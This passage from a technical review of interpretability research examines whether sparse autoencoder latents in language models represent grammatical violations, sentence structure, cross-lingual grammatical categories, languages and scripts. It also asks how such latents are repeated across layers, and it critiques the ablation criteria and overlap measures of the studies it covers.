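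They then ablated the top-ranked latents together (15 in GPT-2) and measured the change in each sentence's log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. As a control, they ablated the same number of latents chosen at random from those with a non-zero score. This is a better control than the one in LinguaLens, because a latent with a non-zero score must have fired on at least some of the sentences. The top-ranked latents may still be much more active than the controls, in which case ablating them would have a larger effect whatever they represent.

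### Three criteria for a detector

If ablating a latent makes ungrammatical sentences more probable, the latent might be a violation detector. But it might also affect all sentences, for example by making the model expect rarer words. Hardy and Padó therefore require a detector to meet three criteria in the same layer:

- **Effect:** ablation raises the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences, and does so more than the control.
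- **Stability:** ablation changes the log-likelihood of grammatical sentences by less than 0.05 on average, with no significant difference from the control.
- **Preference:** after ablation, the ungrammatical sentences have a higher average log-likelihood than the grammatical ones, and this margin is larger than in the control.

Stability is the causal counterpart of exclusivity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies a similar test to a toy model whose true features are known. It ablates the latent that matches a feature and compares the drop in that feature's output with the average change across all the others. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so the test has to use grammatical sentences as a proxy for everything that should stay the same.

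Filler-gap dependencies show how a promising group of latents can fail to be specific to ungrammaticality. In "I know what she bought", the "filler" is "what", and the "gap" is the empty place after "bought" where the object would normally go. "I know what she bought the vase" is ungrammatical because a noun phrase occupies the gap. Ablating 15 latents in layer 10 of GPT-2 raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical filler-gap sentences by 0.59, compared with 0.05 in the control. If these are natural logarithms, the sentences became about 1.8 times as probable. But the ablation also raised the log-likelihood of the grammatical sentences by 0.20, four times the permitted change, so about a third of the effect has nothing to do with the violation.

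The preference criterion is harder to interpret because it compares the two sentences' absolute likelihoods after ablation, which also depend on word frequency and on how much the model favoured one sentence before ablation. Only the difference from the control isolates the effect of the chosen latents. For filler-gap dependencies, the margin is 0.31 with the candidates and −0.07 with the control, a difference of 0.38. The changes in likelihood give the same figure: (0.59 − 0.20) − (0.05 − 0.04) = 0.38.

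The table below shows this calculation for several phenomena in GPT-2. The differences are calculated from the unrounded figures, and the last column shows whether the paper gives the phenomenon a tick for preference.

| Phenomenon | Change, ungrammatical | Change, grammatical | Margin, candidates | Margin, control | Difference | Tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependency | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.31 | −0.07 | +0.38 | Yes |
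| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | +0.53 | +0.22 | +0.31 | Yes |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.52 | −0.65 | +0.13 | No |
| Ellipsis | +0.38 | +0.29 | −3.36 | −3.43 | +0.08 | No |
| Licensing of words like "ever" | +0.25 | +0.17 | +3.90 | +3.82 | +0.08 | Yes |
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.12 | −0.15 | +0.03 | No |
| Island effects | −0.80 | −0.73 | 0.00 | +0.06 | −0.05 | Yes |

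Ellipsis and the licensing of "ever" have the same difference, but only licensing gets a tick, because GPT-2 already gave the ungrammatical licensing sentences a higher average likelihood before any ablation. Island effects, which concern phrases that a question word cannot move out of, get a tick even though the candidates did worse than the control. For subject-verb agreement, the ablation raised the likelihood of grammatical sentences almost as much as that of ungrammatical ones, so these latents hardly distinguish the two.

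### How many phenomena pass?

Hardy and Padó count a phenomenon as passing a criterion if it passes in at least one of the four layers. In each cell below, the first number is how many of the 13 phenomena also pass the statistical test, and the second is how many pass without it.

| Model | Effect | Stability | Preference | All three in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 9 / 11 | 6 / 6 | 5 / 10 | 1 / 2 |
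| Gemma 3, 270M | 13 / 13 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 3, 1B | 13 / 13 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 8 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 10 / 10 | 0 / 1 | 4 / 8 | 0 / 1 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 6 / 6 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 9 | 0 / 1 |

With the statistical test, 59 of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon pass the effect criterion, but only one passes all three criteria. A general detector of ungrammaticality would have to be a latent that all the phenomena consistently share, and the researchers found none.

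Even the one success is doubtful. A second table in the paper lists each phenomenon in GPT-2 at the layer where it meets the most criteria, and none of them passes stability. The researchers attribute the different counts in the two tables to different ways of selecting layers, but that cannot explain this discrepancy, because a layer that met all three criteria should have appeared in the second table.

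On the other hand, the criteria are sometimes too strict. Stability requires that the change not differ significantly from the control's, and with enough sentence pairs even a trivial difference becomes significant. For irregular forms in GPT-2, ablating the candidates changed the grammatical sentences by 0.016 and the control changed them by 0.029. Both changes are well within the limit, but the phenomenon fails stability because they differ significantly. Determiner-noun agreement ("these books" against "these book") fails stability for the same reason, and fails preference only because the grammatical sentences were so far ahead before ablation. It would pass all three criteria if stability required only a change below 0.05 and preference only a significant advantage over the control. Even then, the result would be a group of 15 latents for one type of agreement, not a general detector.

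A group of 15 latents could fail because of a few unselective ones, so Hardy and Padó repeated the test with only the highest-ranked latent. Stability still mostly failed, though they give no figures. This is the study's most direct test of "one feature per phenomenon". The top latent usually affected grammatical sentences too, but a lower-ranked one might be more selective.

### Why did the search find so little?

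Hardy and Padó offer three possible explanations: their score may pick the wrong latents, the SAEs may have absorbed the relevant latents into others, or the signal may be spread over several layers. A fourth possibility is that the models have no such detector.

The score may be a poor way to find detectors because it depends only on the difference between average activations. Suppose that latent A has an average activation of 10 on grammatical sentences and 11 on ungrammatical ones, while latent B has averages of 0 and 0.8. A ranks higher because its difference is 1, but B is much closer to a detector of ungrammaticality. Ablating A would also disturb the grammatical sentences, which is how most candidates failed.

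Another problem is that the search is better at finding latents that react to an error than latents that make the error improbable. In "the dogs barks at night", the model gives "barks" a low probability while it is processing "dogs". Up to that point, the sentence is identical to its grammatical counterpart, so every latent has the same activation in both, and a latent that enforces agreement there adds nothing to its score. A latent that fires on "barks" does raise its score, but it can only affect the probability of "at night".

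More generally, differences in activation are a poor guide to what an ablation will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that these differences do not in general determine the effect of an intervention. Running a model on ordinary text only shows how its output changes along the directions in which its activations vary. An ablation can move the activations in other directions, and two models that agree on all the observed activations can respond to that move in opposite ways.

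Guo and colleagues tested how well activations and gradients predict the effect of ablating a latent, using eleven tasks that included prompts such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". In an example they selected afterwards, ablating the latent that an activation-based method ranked first hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, gradients correctly predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the score in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe on the activations. The probe may do worse than chance partly because it uses only the last token's activations, so it predicts no change for a latent that fires only on earlier tokens.

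Gradients might still not have found a violation detector. The latents Hardy and Padó chose usually did affect ungrammatical sentences but were not selective. A better search could use gradients to estimate each latent's effect on both sentences and rank the latents by the difference.

Absorption would account for the lack of selectivity. If a latent for a particular word has absorbed part of the violation signal, ablating it also removes information the model uses for grammatical sentences. A signal spread over several layers is a less convincing explanation. If other layers could compensate for the ablation, it should have only a weak effect on ungrammatical sentences, but most phenomena passed the test for that effect.

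### Models do represent grammaticality

Two recent studies make it harder to argue that the models have no information about grammaticality. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a very simple probe on 25 models. They averaged the final-layer vectors of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its centred vector points towards the grammatical side.

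Li and Kim fitted this direction on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 sets in BLiMP. It did clearly better than a probe with shuffled labels on 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, and on 94.0% in the largest, Qwen3-14B. A direction fitted on one phenomenon also often worked on others. To check that the direction did not merely track probability, they refitted it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model. But the signal is not strong. Even in the five models with the clearest results, mean accuracy in English was about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing.

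*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probe distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in BLiMP better than the models' own probabilities did, but was worse at distinguishing plausible from implausible sentences. A probe restricted to about ten coordinates from all the layers still worked well. Random sets of coordinates also carried some of the signal, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers.

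So the information exists, but neither study shows that the models use it. Both probes mostly read the vector on a sentence's last token, usually a full stop, and nothing the model computes there can change the probability of the words before it. The direction might instead help the model predict the next sentence, since a text with one error may well contain more. Li and Kim ask whether grammatical and ungrammatical sentences cluster in training text but do not test it.

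Removing their direction from the residual stream in the middle of a sentence and applying the three criteria could distinguish between two of the explanations above. If the removal helped ungrammatical sentences selectively, the model would have something like a detector that the SAEs had failed to isolate. If it changed nothing, the model might represent grammaticality without using it to penalise errors.

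### Latents for competing readings

Evidence for structural latents comes from garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an analysis that turns out to be wrong. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill may be what the politician signed, in which case a comma can follow, or it may be the subject of the next clause, as in "After the politician signed the bill was law". Similarly, "The guitarist knew the song" could end there or continue with "was too long". In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) used 24 sentences of each type to find the latents that influence a model's choice between the two continuations.

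They used the circuit-finding method of Marks and colleagues. A faithfulness of 1 again means the selected latents alone reproduce the full model's preference.

| Sentence type | Model | Latents | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Pythia-70M | 65 | 3.48 |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Gemma-2-2b | 182 | 0.23 |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Pythia-70M | 155 | 0.20 |
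| "The guitarist knew the song" | Gemma-2-2b | 179 | 0.07 |

These counts don't estimate how many latents the sentences require. A faithfulness of 3.48 means that the 65 latents produce a preference more than three times as strong as the full model's, so the circuit probably leaves out many latents that weaken the preference. To get a faithfulness close to 1, Hanna and Mueller needed many hundreds of latents in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma. Most of the latents in Pythia's two circuits each respond to a single word. One fires only on "the", which has no obvious connection with either reading.

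The later layers contain latents that look much more like grammar. The researchers labelled them by hand because they found that language models label syntactic latents poorly. One Pythia latent fires on subjects of embedded clauses, such as "the song" in "knew the song was too long". Another fires on objects and on nouns after prepositions. English uses the same pronoun forms in both positions, as in "saw him" and "with him", so the latent may correspond to a case rather than to the category of object. A third fires wherever a subordinate clause could end, given only the words so far. In the full sentence, the clause continues past many of those points, so measuring the latent's precision against a treebank would underrate it.

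To test whether these latents affect Pythia's predictions, Hanna and Mueller changed them in groups. For sentences like the one about the politician, they set the subject latents to 2.0 and the object latents to zero on the final noun. They also turned the clause-end latents on at the verb and off at the noun. Pythia then rated "was" as more likely than the comma, reversing its usual ranking. For sentences like the one about the guitarist, where Pythia normally rates "was" as more likely than the full stop, the opposite changes reversed the ranking. Changing the same number of random latents had no such effect. The results also held on almost 16,000 further sentences, although the researchers had found the latents using a few dozen.

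This is better causal evidence than the violation study offers, but it does not meet the same standard of selectivity. Hanna and Mueller report no test of whether the intervention affects unrelated sentences. In Gemma, they set the object latents to 100 and the subject latents to zero for the guitarist sentences. The probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, and the probability of "was" fell to about a billionth. The full stop became more likely than "was", but almost all the probability went to other words. Because they changed several groups of latents at once, the experiment also cannot show whether changing a single subject latent would have been enough.

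Another possibility is that models store a word together with its role, with one latent for "actor" as a subject and another for "actor" as an object. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested how well SAEs trained on whole-sentence vectors matched such pairings. Unsurprisingly, ordinary TopK SAEs matched them less well than SAEs whose training included the pairings as labels. An SAE trained without labels may therefore divide up sentence structure in some other way.

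### Both readings at once

Psycholinguists have long debated whether people consider one reading of an ambiguous sentence at a time or several. Hanna and Mueller found that Pythia activates latents for both readings. For each sentence type, on average more than half of the latents for each reading were active. If the model activated only one reading's latents for each sentence, the two averages could not both exceed 50%. A separate probe for grammatical relations also gave both readings some probability, but this is weaker evidence because it did the same on most sentences that allow only one reading.

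A latent's causal effect also depends on which behaviour one measures. Hanna and Mueller asked Gemma comprehension questions about complete garden-path sentences. For "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for instance, they would ask whether the boy fed the chicken. The correct answer is no, because the sentence means that the boy who was fed the chicken smiled. Gemma answered 83.3% of the questions correctly for sentences of the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type. However, the latents that influenced these answers had almost no overlap with those that influenced the next word (0% and 0.2%), and changing the structural latents barely affected accuracy. Many of the influential latents promoted "Yes" or "No", and some of those for "Yes" fire on phrases like "Of course". The subject and object latents therefore help the model predict the next word but have little effect on its answers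 about who did what.

### Filler-gap dependencies and negation

For filler-gap dependencies, some of the most direct causal evidence comes from attention heads instead of SAE latents. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) scaled the output of several heads in Pythia-1B and improved the model's accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap pairs. The researchers identified the heads using sentences with object gaps, but the improvement extended to subject gaps, gaps after prepositions and long-distance dependencies. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement also improved, but only where a prepositional phrase or relative clause separates the subject from the verb. The heads may therefore link distant words in general, in which case a latent specific to filler-gap dependencies would be the wrong kind of unit to look for.

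A model may also learn a construction without learning its limits. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) cites earlier experiments that found some evidence of a shared representation for filler-gap dependencies but not for the constraints on them. The GPT-2 results fit this pattern, since ablating the candidates affected filler-gap pairs fairly selectively but had no effect in the expected direction on islands.

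Words like "ever" and "any" usually need a negative or similar word earlier in the sentence, as in "nobody has ever left". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) looks for latents that represent negation by selecting those with the largest average difference between negative and positive sentences, then combines their decoder directions to steer the model. To connect these latents with the licensing of "ever", researchers would have to ablate them after "nobody has" and check that "ever" becomes less probable while equally common adverbs, such as "already", do not.

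## Do different languages share one latent for the same category?

A latent that fires on English plurals might only be responding to a final "s". If it also fires on plurals in Finnish, which end in "t", and in Indonesian, which can form a plural by repeating the noun, a shared spelling can't be the explanation. Comparing languages is therefore a strict test of whether a latent represents a category or a list of word forms. A latent could combine separate lists from several languages, but an SAE would be unlikely to group them unless the model represented the words similarly. The test requires languages that mark the category differently, so comparing only English, French and Spanish wouldn't be enough, because all three write most of their plurals with an "s".

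Llama-3-8B seems to have latents that respond to number, gender and tense in many languages, and changing a single one can alter a translation. But each category involves a group of latents. The language of a text comes closer to having a single latent, although that latent may depend more on the script than on the language.

### Finding latents that languages share

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. They used treebanks for the same 23 languages, including Arabic, Czech, Turkish and Vietnamese. They compared 14 grammatical values: four cases, two genders, two numbers, three persons, two tenses and negation. For each value in each language, they trained a probe on the residual stream at layer 16, halfway through the model.

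Each of these probes adds up the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence and predicts whether the sentence contains, for example, a plural. The team also trained an SAE on the same layer of each model, with eight latents per dimension, and used gradients to estimate how strongly each latent influences each probe. A few latents had most of the influence, and many others had a little. For every value and language, the team kept the 32 most influential latents. Since 32 is a fixed cut-off, the study doesn't measure how many latents a category needs.

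The team then compared the lists across languages, dividing the number of latents that the lists share by the number that appear on any of them. This overlap reached 50% for some values, which for two lists of 32 means sharing about 21 latents (21/43 = 0.49). Two random lists of 32 from a dictionary of 32,768 latents would share 0.03 latents on average. The overlap was greater for categories that many languages have, such as number. It was similar in the two models, so training on a more even mixture of languages did not noticeably increase sharing.

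It is hard to say whether 50% is high or low. Two probes trained on different halves of the same English treebank would also produce somewhat different lists, especially among the weak latents near the bottom. If their overlap were 60%, an overlap of 50% between languages would be close to the maximum. But some latents may appear on many lists for reasons unrelated to grammar. Longer sentences have larger sums and are more likely to contain a plural, so a latent that only tracked sentence length could help the plural probe in every language.

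The lists for different values overlap too, by 13.9% on average and by 40.6% for singular and masculine. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both values at once, such as French "il". That is plausible, but it means many of these latents aren't exclusive to one value.

The individual latents are better evidence for sharing. The examples for latent 31536 include English "students", German "Frauen" ("women"), Finnish "taiteilijat" ("artists") and Indonesian "lelaki-lelaki" ("men"), which form the plural in four different ways. Finnish was not among the 23 languages the team used to find the latent. The examples for latent 10710, a past-tense latent, come from English, German, Finnish and Dutch but are less varied, because all four contain a form of "was" in nearly the same sentence. The team picked these examples by hand and gives no precision or recall for either latent.

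### Ablating the shared latents

To test whether the probes depend on shared latents, the team ablated every latent listed for at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. They then ablated only the top quarter of these latents, ranked by number of languages and strength of effect. Performance still fell to 64%, so the other three quarters contributed little.

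This is good evidence that a fairly small set of latents carries the information in many languages, but weaker evidence that the model uses them. The team had chosen the latents for their influence on the probes, so it isn't surprising that the probes failed without them. The ranking also favours both strong latents and widely shared ones, so the result can't separate the two. The researchers noticed that some latents with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model generates.

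### Changing one latent during translation

A translation experiment tests generation directly. For each of tense, gender and number, the team chose the shared latent with the most interpretable activations. As the model translated a sentence, they set the latent at the last token of each step to a multiple of its highest observed value. They tested English, French, German and Turkish, but omitted the gender test for Turkish because it has no grammatical gender.

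The researchers scored the edits by feeding translations produced with and without the edit back into the unmodified model and checking whether the probe's label had changed. They ran 64 examples for each setting. Editing one latent often produced the intended change, such as a masculine pronoun instead of a feminine one, but for some categories it often failed. They also had to adjust the edit's strength for each category and language, and some outputs became nonsense.

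The edits rarely changed the labels for other categories, as expected if a latent is exclusive to one category. However, an edit counts as selective if no other probe's label changes, so an edit that left the translation untouched would also get a perfect score. Selectivity is therefore informative only where the edit also succeeded.

The gender experiment leaves open whether the languages share a latent for grammatical gender or one for male and female people. In the published examples, the pronoun depends on a person's name: "Sam" leads to "he", "Charlotte" to "elle" and "Lukas" to "er". A latent for male and female people could handle all of these without representing grammatical gender. Nouns for things could help distinguish the two. The sun is feminine in German ("die Sonne") and masculine in French ("le soleil"), so a shared latent for feminine grammatical gender would have to fire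 on the German noun but not the French one. Latent 22860 is among the most influential for all 15 languages in the study that have grammatical gender, but Brinkmann and colleagues don't report how it responds to such pairs.

The same doubt applies to number. Turkish nouns stay singular after a numeral, so "three books" is "üç kitap", literally "three book". A latent for the grammatical plural and a latent for the idea of more than one would both pass the translation test, but only the second should fire on "kitap" here.

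### Latents for a whole language

The language of a text is not a grammatical category, but it is probably the simplest candidate for a single latent. Nearly every token in a French text is French, and labelling the text requires no grammatical analysis. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such latents in Gemma 2 (with 2 and 9 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the same 100 sentences in ten languages. For each language, they ranked the latents in a layer by a simple difference:

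ν = mean activation in this language − average of the mean activations in the other nine

For most languages, the top latent had a far higher ν than the next, and the researchers conclude that this one latent is usually enough to mark the language. But for some languages, the second latent was also strong. A high ν also doesn't guarantee that a latent is exclusive to one language, because ν, like the score used to search for violation detectors, depends only on a difference between averages.

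These latents respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues placed French and Korean nouns at the end of Spanish sentences and compared them with the same nouns on their own. The Spanish context raised the Spanish latent's activation on the noun and lowered the activation of the latent for the noun's own language. Both changes were larger for French nouns than for Korean ones. The experiment had only five sentences per language, but the direction of the effect is hard to reconcile with a latent that only detects Spanish words.

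Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, used a different rule, which they call SAE-LAPE. It depends on how often a latent fires instead of how strongly. They studied the MLP outputs in all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, using 15 languages. If pₖ is the share of tokens in language k on which a latent fires, the rule converts these shares into proportions and computes their entropy:

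qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₅)

entropy = −Σ qₖ ln qₖ

Low entropy means the latent fires mostly in a few languages. For example, a latent might fire on 30% of Thai tokens, 6% of Hindi tokens and no tokens in any other language. Dividing each rate by their sum gives proportions of 0.83 and 0.17, and the entropy is 0.45. A latent that fired equally often in all 15 languages would have an entropy of ln 15 = 2.71.

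To count as language-specific, a latent must also meet three conditions:

- It fires on more than 10% of the tokens in at least one language.
- It fires in at least 98% of the examples in that language.
- In every other language, it fires less than half as often as in the language where it fires most.

The Thai latent could qualify, because 6% is less than half of 30%. But these conditions alone would also admit a latent that fired on 30% of Thai tokens and 14% of tokens in each of the other 14 languages. With equal amounts of text, only 30/(30 + 14 × 14) = 13% of its firings would be on Thai. So a "language-specific" latent, as the term is used here, doesn't have to fire on only one language.

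Of about two million latents, 540 met the conditions, an average of 36 per language. This is just over two per language in each layer, although most are in the middle and later layers. Two English latents in the last layer seem to distinguish conversational from formal writing. One Turkish latent also responds strongly to verb endings in Romance languages, and one Japanese latent also responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words.

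Some of the labels must be incomplete. A language model labelled the latents from their strongest activations, and it described one Thai latent as responding to the word "Thailand". But a latent must fire on more than a tenth of a language's tokens to be selected, and "Thailand" can't be that common. On new examples, the labels had an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64, so they missed many of the weaker activations.

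### Is one latent per language enough?

A single latent can be enough to recognise a language without being the only one that the model uses. Deng and colleagues tested this by ablating one French latent or two. They removed the component of the residual stream that lies along a latent's decoder direction:

x′ = x − d(d · x)

where d has length 1. This removes more than setting the latent to zero would, because other latents and the SAE's reconstruction error may also contribute along the same direction. The team then measured the change in the model's loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token.

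Ablating a language's top two latents raised the loss much more for that language than for others. In some layers of Gemma-2-2b, ablating both French latents raised the loss on French by more than the sum of their separate effects. For Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was close to the sum. The second French latent is also among the top two Spanish latents in six layers, so it may represent something Romance languages share.

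Deng and colleagues call this relationship synergistic. Each latent may compensate when the other is missing, though the LinguaLens experiment on groups of latents failed to show this for similes and politeness. The relationship could also arise if both latents add to one French signal. For example, if each latent contributes one unit and the loss rises with the square of the amount removed, removing each latent separately raises the loss by 1, for a total of 2, while removing both at once raises it by 2² = 4. In either case, removing both latents harms the model's French more than removing one, so the top latent does not carry the whole signal.

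Andrylie and colleagues intervened only on whole groups, so their results can't show how much a single latent contributes. Suppressing all of a language's latents made the model worse at predicting that language and had relatively little effect on the others. English was an exception, perhaps because the model divides it among narrower latents that fire too rarely to be selected. Activating a group made the model more likely to write in the target language, but stronger activation produced more incoherent text. Used as a classifier, the groups identified languages almost as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

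The team also suppressed the latents that all 15 languages share. At the strongest setting, perplexity increased by 10% for English and French and by 26% for Bulgarian and Turkish, although the team describes the effect as even across languages. A shared latent may still matter more for some languages than for others.

### Language or script?

Most of these languages can also be told apart by their writing. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) separated language from script by converting text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters. They compared the latents that the SAE-LAPE method selected for the original and converted versions. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and between the converted text and English it was near zero. Even removing the accents from the converted Hindi changed most of the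 selected latents.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. The overlap with the original often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese. It was lower for several languages in the Latin alphabet, where letters alone do less to identify the language. A "Hindi latent" is therefore usually a latent for Hindi in its own script. Similarly, the Arabic script latent in the 2023 case study was not specific to the Arabic language.

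Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B showed the same separation, even though Verma and colleagues found that these larger models could translate converted text reasonably well. A failure to understand such text therefore probably doesn't explain the separation. A stronger objection is that software produced the conversions, which may not resemble the way people write Hindi in Latin letters. Hindi and Urdu offer a more natural comparison, but as *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) points out, their vocabularies differ and their scripts don't correspond neatly. Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, would avoid both problems.

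None of this contradicts the evidence for shared plural latents. SAE-LAPE selects latents that fire mostly in particular languages, so it would exclude a plural latent that fired in twenty languages. Verma and colleagues also found that the units selected in both scripts were the best predictors of a language's family, syntax and sound system. But their causal tests changed neurons rather than latents, so the tests don't show whether the model relies on the latents selected in both scripts.

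### Why do English and Chinese seem to share so little?

In Llama-3.1-8B, Jing and colleagues found lower overlap between English and Chinese in morphology and syntax, even though the closely related Llama-3-8B has shared grammatical latents. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the two studies compared different things.

Chinese has very little inflection. Its verbs don't change for tense or person, its nouns have no gender or case endings, and the plural suffix "men" is optional and mostly limited to words for people. Few of the 14 values that Brinkmann and colleagues studied therefore have a clear equivalent in Chinese, which may be why LinguaLens has so few morphological pairs. By contrast, 15 of the 23 languages Brinkmann and colleagues used are Indo-European, so many of their comparisons were between related languages with similar categories.

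The measures differ as well. LinguaLens keeps at most ten latents for each phenomenon. A plural latent that ranked first in English and fifteenth in Chinese would be on both lists if each had 32 latents, but on only one if each had ten. Overlap between the lists also can't show whether a latent found in one language has an effect in the other. The translation experiment tested this, but not with Chinese.

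The SAEs may add to the difference. Brinkmann and colleagues trained their SAE mostly on English text, and it preserved 93% of the model's predictive benefit from that layer in English but only 81% in Chinese. An SAE trained this way is unlikely to learn latents that are useful only for Chinese, which would make the languages look more alike than they are. The study also covers only one middle layer. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites earlier evidence that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in the middle layers and diverge again near the output.

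The difference in script alone doesn't explain the LinguaLens result, because the semantic and pragmatic pairs had the same difference and overlapped more. The lack of inflection in Chinese doesn't explain the result for syntax either, because Chinese has passives and relative clauses but builds them differently. It usually marks the passive with the word "bei" before the verb, where English uses "be" and a participle, and it puts relative clauses before the noun. A search that adds or removes these markers may find latents for "bei" in one language and for participles in the other, even if the model also has a latent for the passive in both. A more direct test than comparing the lists of latents would be to ablate the English passive latents and measure whether Chinese sentences with "bei" become less probable than their active counterparts.

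## Is a phenomenon represented in one layer or across many?

Bondielli and colleagues drew their main conclusions from one layer of Llama-3-8B, and Brinkmann and colleagues searched only one layer. A latent found in one layer usually has similar latents in others, so the claim that a phenomenon is represented in a single layer nearly always fails if taken strictly. Often this is only because the model writes a piece of information once and keeps it, and the SAE for each layer finds it again.

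A phenomenon can be spread across layers in three senses. The model may carry the same information forward, so that the plural of "dogs" is present after both layer 5 and layer 15. It may transform the information, as Pythia does when it uses a plural noun to predict a plural verb. Or it may split the computation, so that no single layer supplies all the information. For example, one layer might detect plurals in "-s", and the next might detect "children" and "mice".

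On a milder reading of the claim, copies of the same information in several layers are harmless. "Plural noun" and "plural verb expected" are arguably two phenomena, and each could have its own latent. The claim is in more trouble if layers split the work, because a latent found in one layer's output would then cover only part of the category.

### Why the same direction turns up in every layer

We should expect copies, because each layer adds to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there. If x₀ is a token's embedding, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer l, the vector after layer L is:

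x_L = x₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Suppose that layer 3 writes the plural along a direction p. The amount of p in the vector changes later only if some layer writes along p again or against it. In this made-up example with three dimensions, p is (1, 0, 0):

| After layer | Added by this layer | Vector for "dogs" | Amount along p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | (2, 1, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | (0, 2, 1) | (2, 3, 1) | 2 |
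| 5 | (0, −1, 3) | (2, 2, 4) | 2 |

An SAE trained after each of these layers will probably have a latent with the direction (1, 0, 0). A researcher who counts latents would report three for the plural, although the model wrote the plural only once. If the choice of verb depends on the amount of p after layer 5, ablating any one of the three latents removes all of it, so adding up their causal effects would give three times the true effect. The circuits of Marks and colleagues include latents from every layer, so their node counts may contain many such repeats.

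The example also shows why a model might write the same information more than once. The amount of p stays at 2, but the vector's length grows from 2.2 to 4.9. Transformer layers typically rescale the vector to a standard length before reading it, so the plural's share falls from 0.89 to 0.41. Earlier layers may therefore have to amplify the plural for a late layer to use it.

### Matching latents between layers

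Researchers can recognise copies of a latent in two layers by running both SAEs on a large text and looking for latents that fire on the same tokens. They can also compare decoder directions without any text, usually with cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

*Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024) compared the weights of SAEs that Google published for Gemma 2, each with about 16,000 latents. The researchers looked for the one-to-one pairing of two layers' latents that minimizes the total squared difference between their weights. Because activations grow from layer to layer, they first multiplied each decoder direction by its latent's firing threshold and adjusted the encoder to compensate. This leaves the SAE's output unchanged but gives each direction a length that reflects how much the latent typically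 contributes.

A language model checked the pairs by comparing the published descriptions of the matched latents and labelling them as the same, possibly the same, or different. Starting from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained substantial for about five layers, roughly a fifth of the model's depth. Chaining the matches between neighbouring layers worked for short distances, but the chains diverged from the direct matches as the distance grew.

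Before layer 10, almost no matched pairs had the same description. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the SAEs, since matching works less well when one SAE activates many more latents per token than its neighbour. Their list of SAEs supports this explanation only for the first few layers. The average number of active latents fluctuates between 59 and 141 in layers 0 to 4, but stays between 68 and 77 in layers 5 to 10, where the matches are still poor. The researchers also suggest that latents in early layers may have several meanings, which would make the descriptions unreliable. The matched latents did fire together to some extent even in early layers, so some pairs may be better matches than their descriptions imply.

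The descriptions are a particular weakness for grammar because they often name a topic instead of a grammatical pattern. Two copies of a plural latent could therefore have the descriptions "groups of workers" and "company names" and count as different. The five-layer figure may be too low for grammatical latents, but nobody has measured it for them separately.

Balagansky and colleagues also tested the matches by skipping a layer. They encoded the vector before that layer, replaced each active latent with its match, and decoded the result with the next SAE. From layer 10 on, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But reusing the reconstruction of the earlier vector, without any matching, worked about as well in those layers and better before layer 10, so the test mostly confirms that neighbouring layers have similar vectors.

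One-to-one matching also cannot show one latent splitting into several. If layer 10 has one latent for plurals and layer 11 has separate latents for plural people and plural objects, the method can pair only one of the two with the layer 10 latent. It has to pair every latent, so it matches the other with an unrelated one.

### Where latents come from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement, so several latents can share a predecessor. For each latent in the residual stream after a layer, they found the latent with the highest cosine similarity in each of three places: the residual stream before that layer, the output of its attention block, and the output of its MLP.

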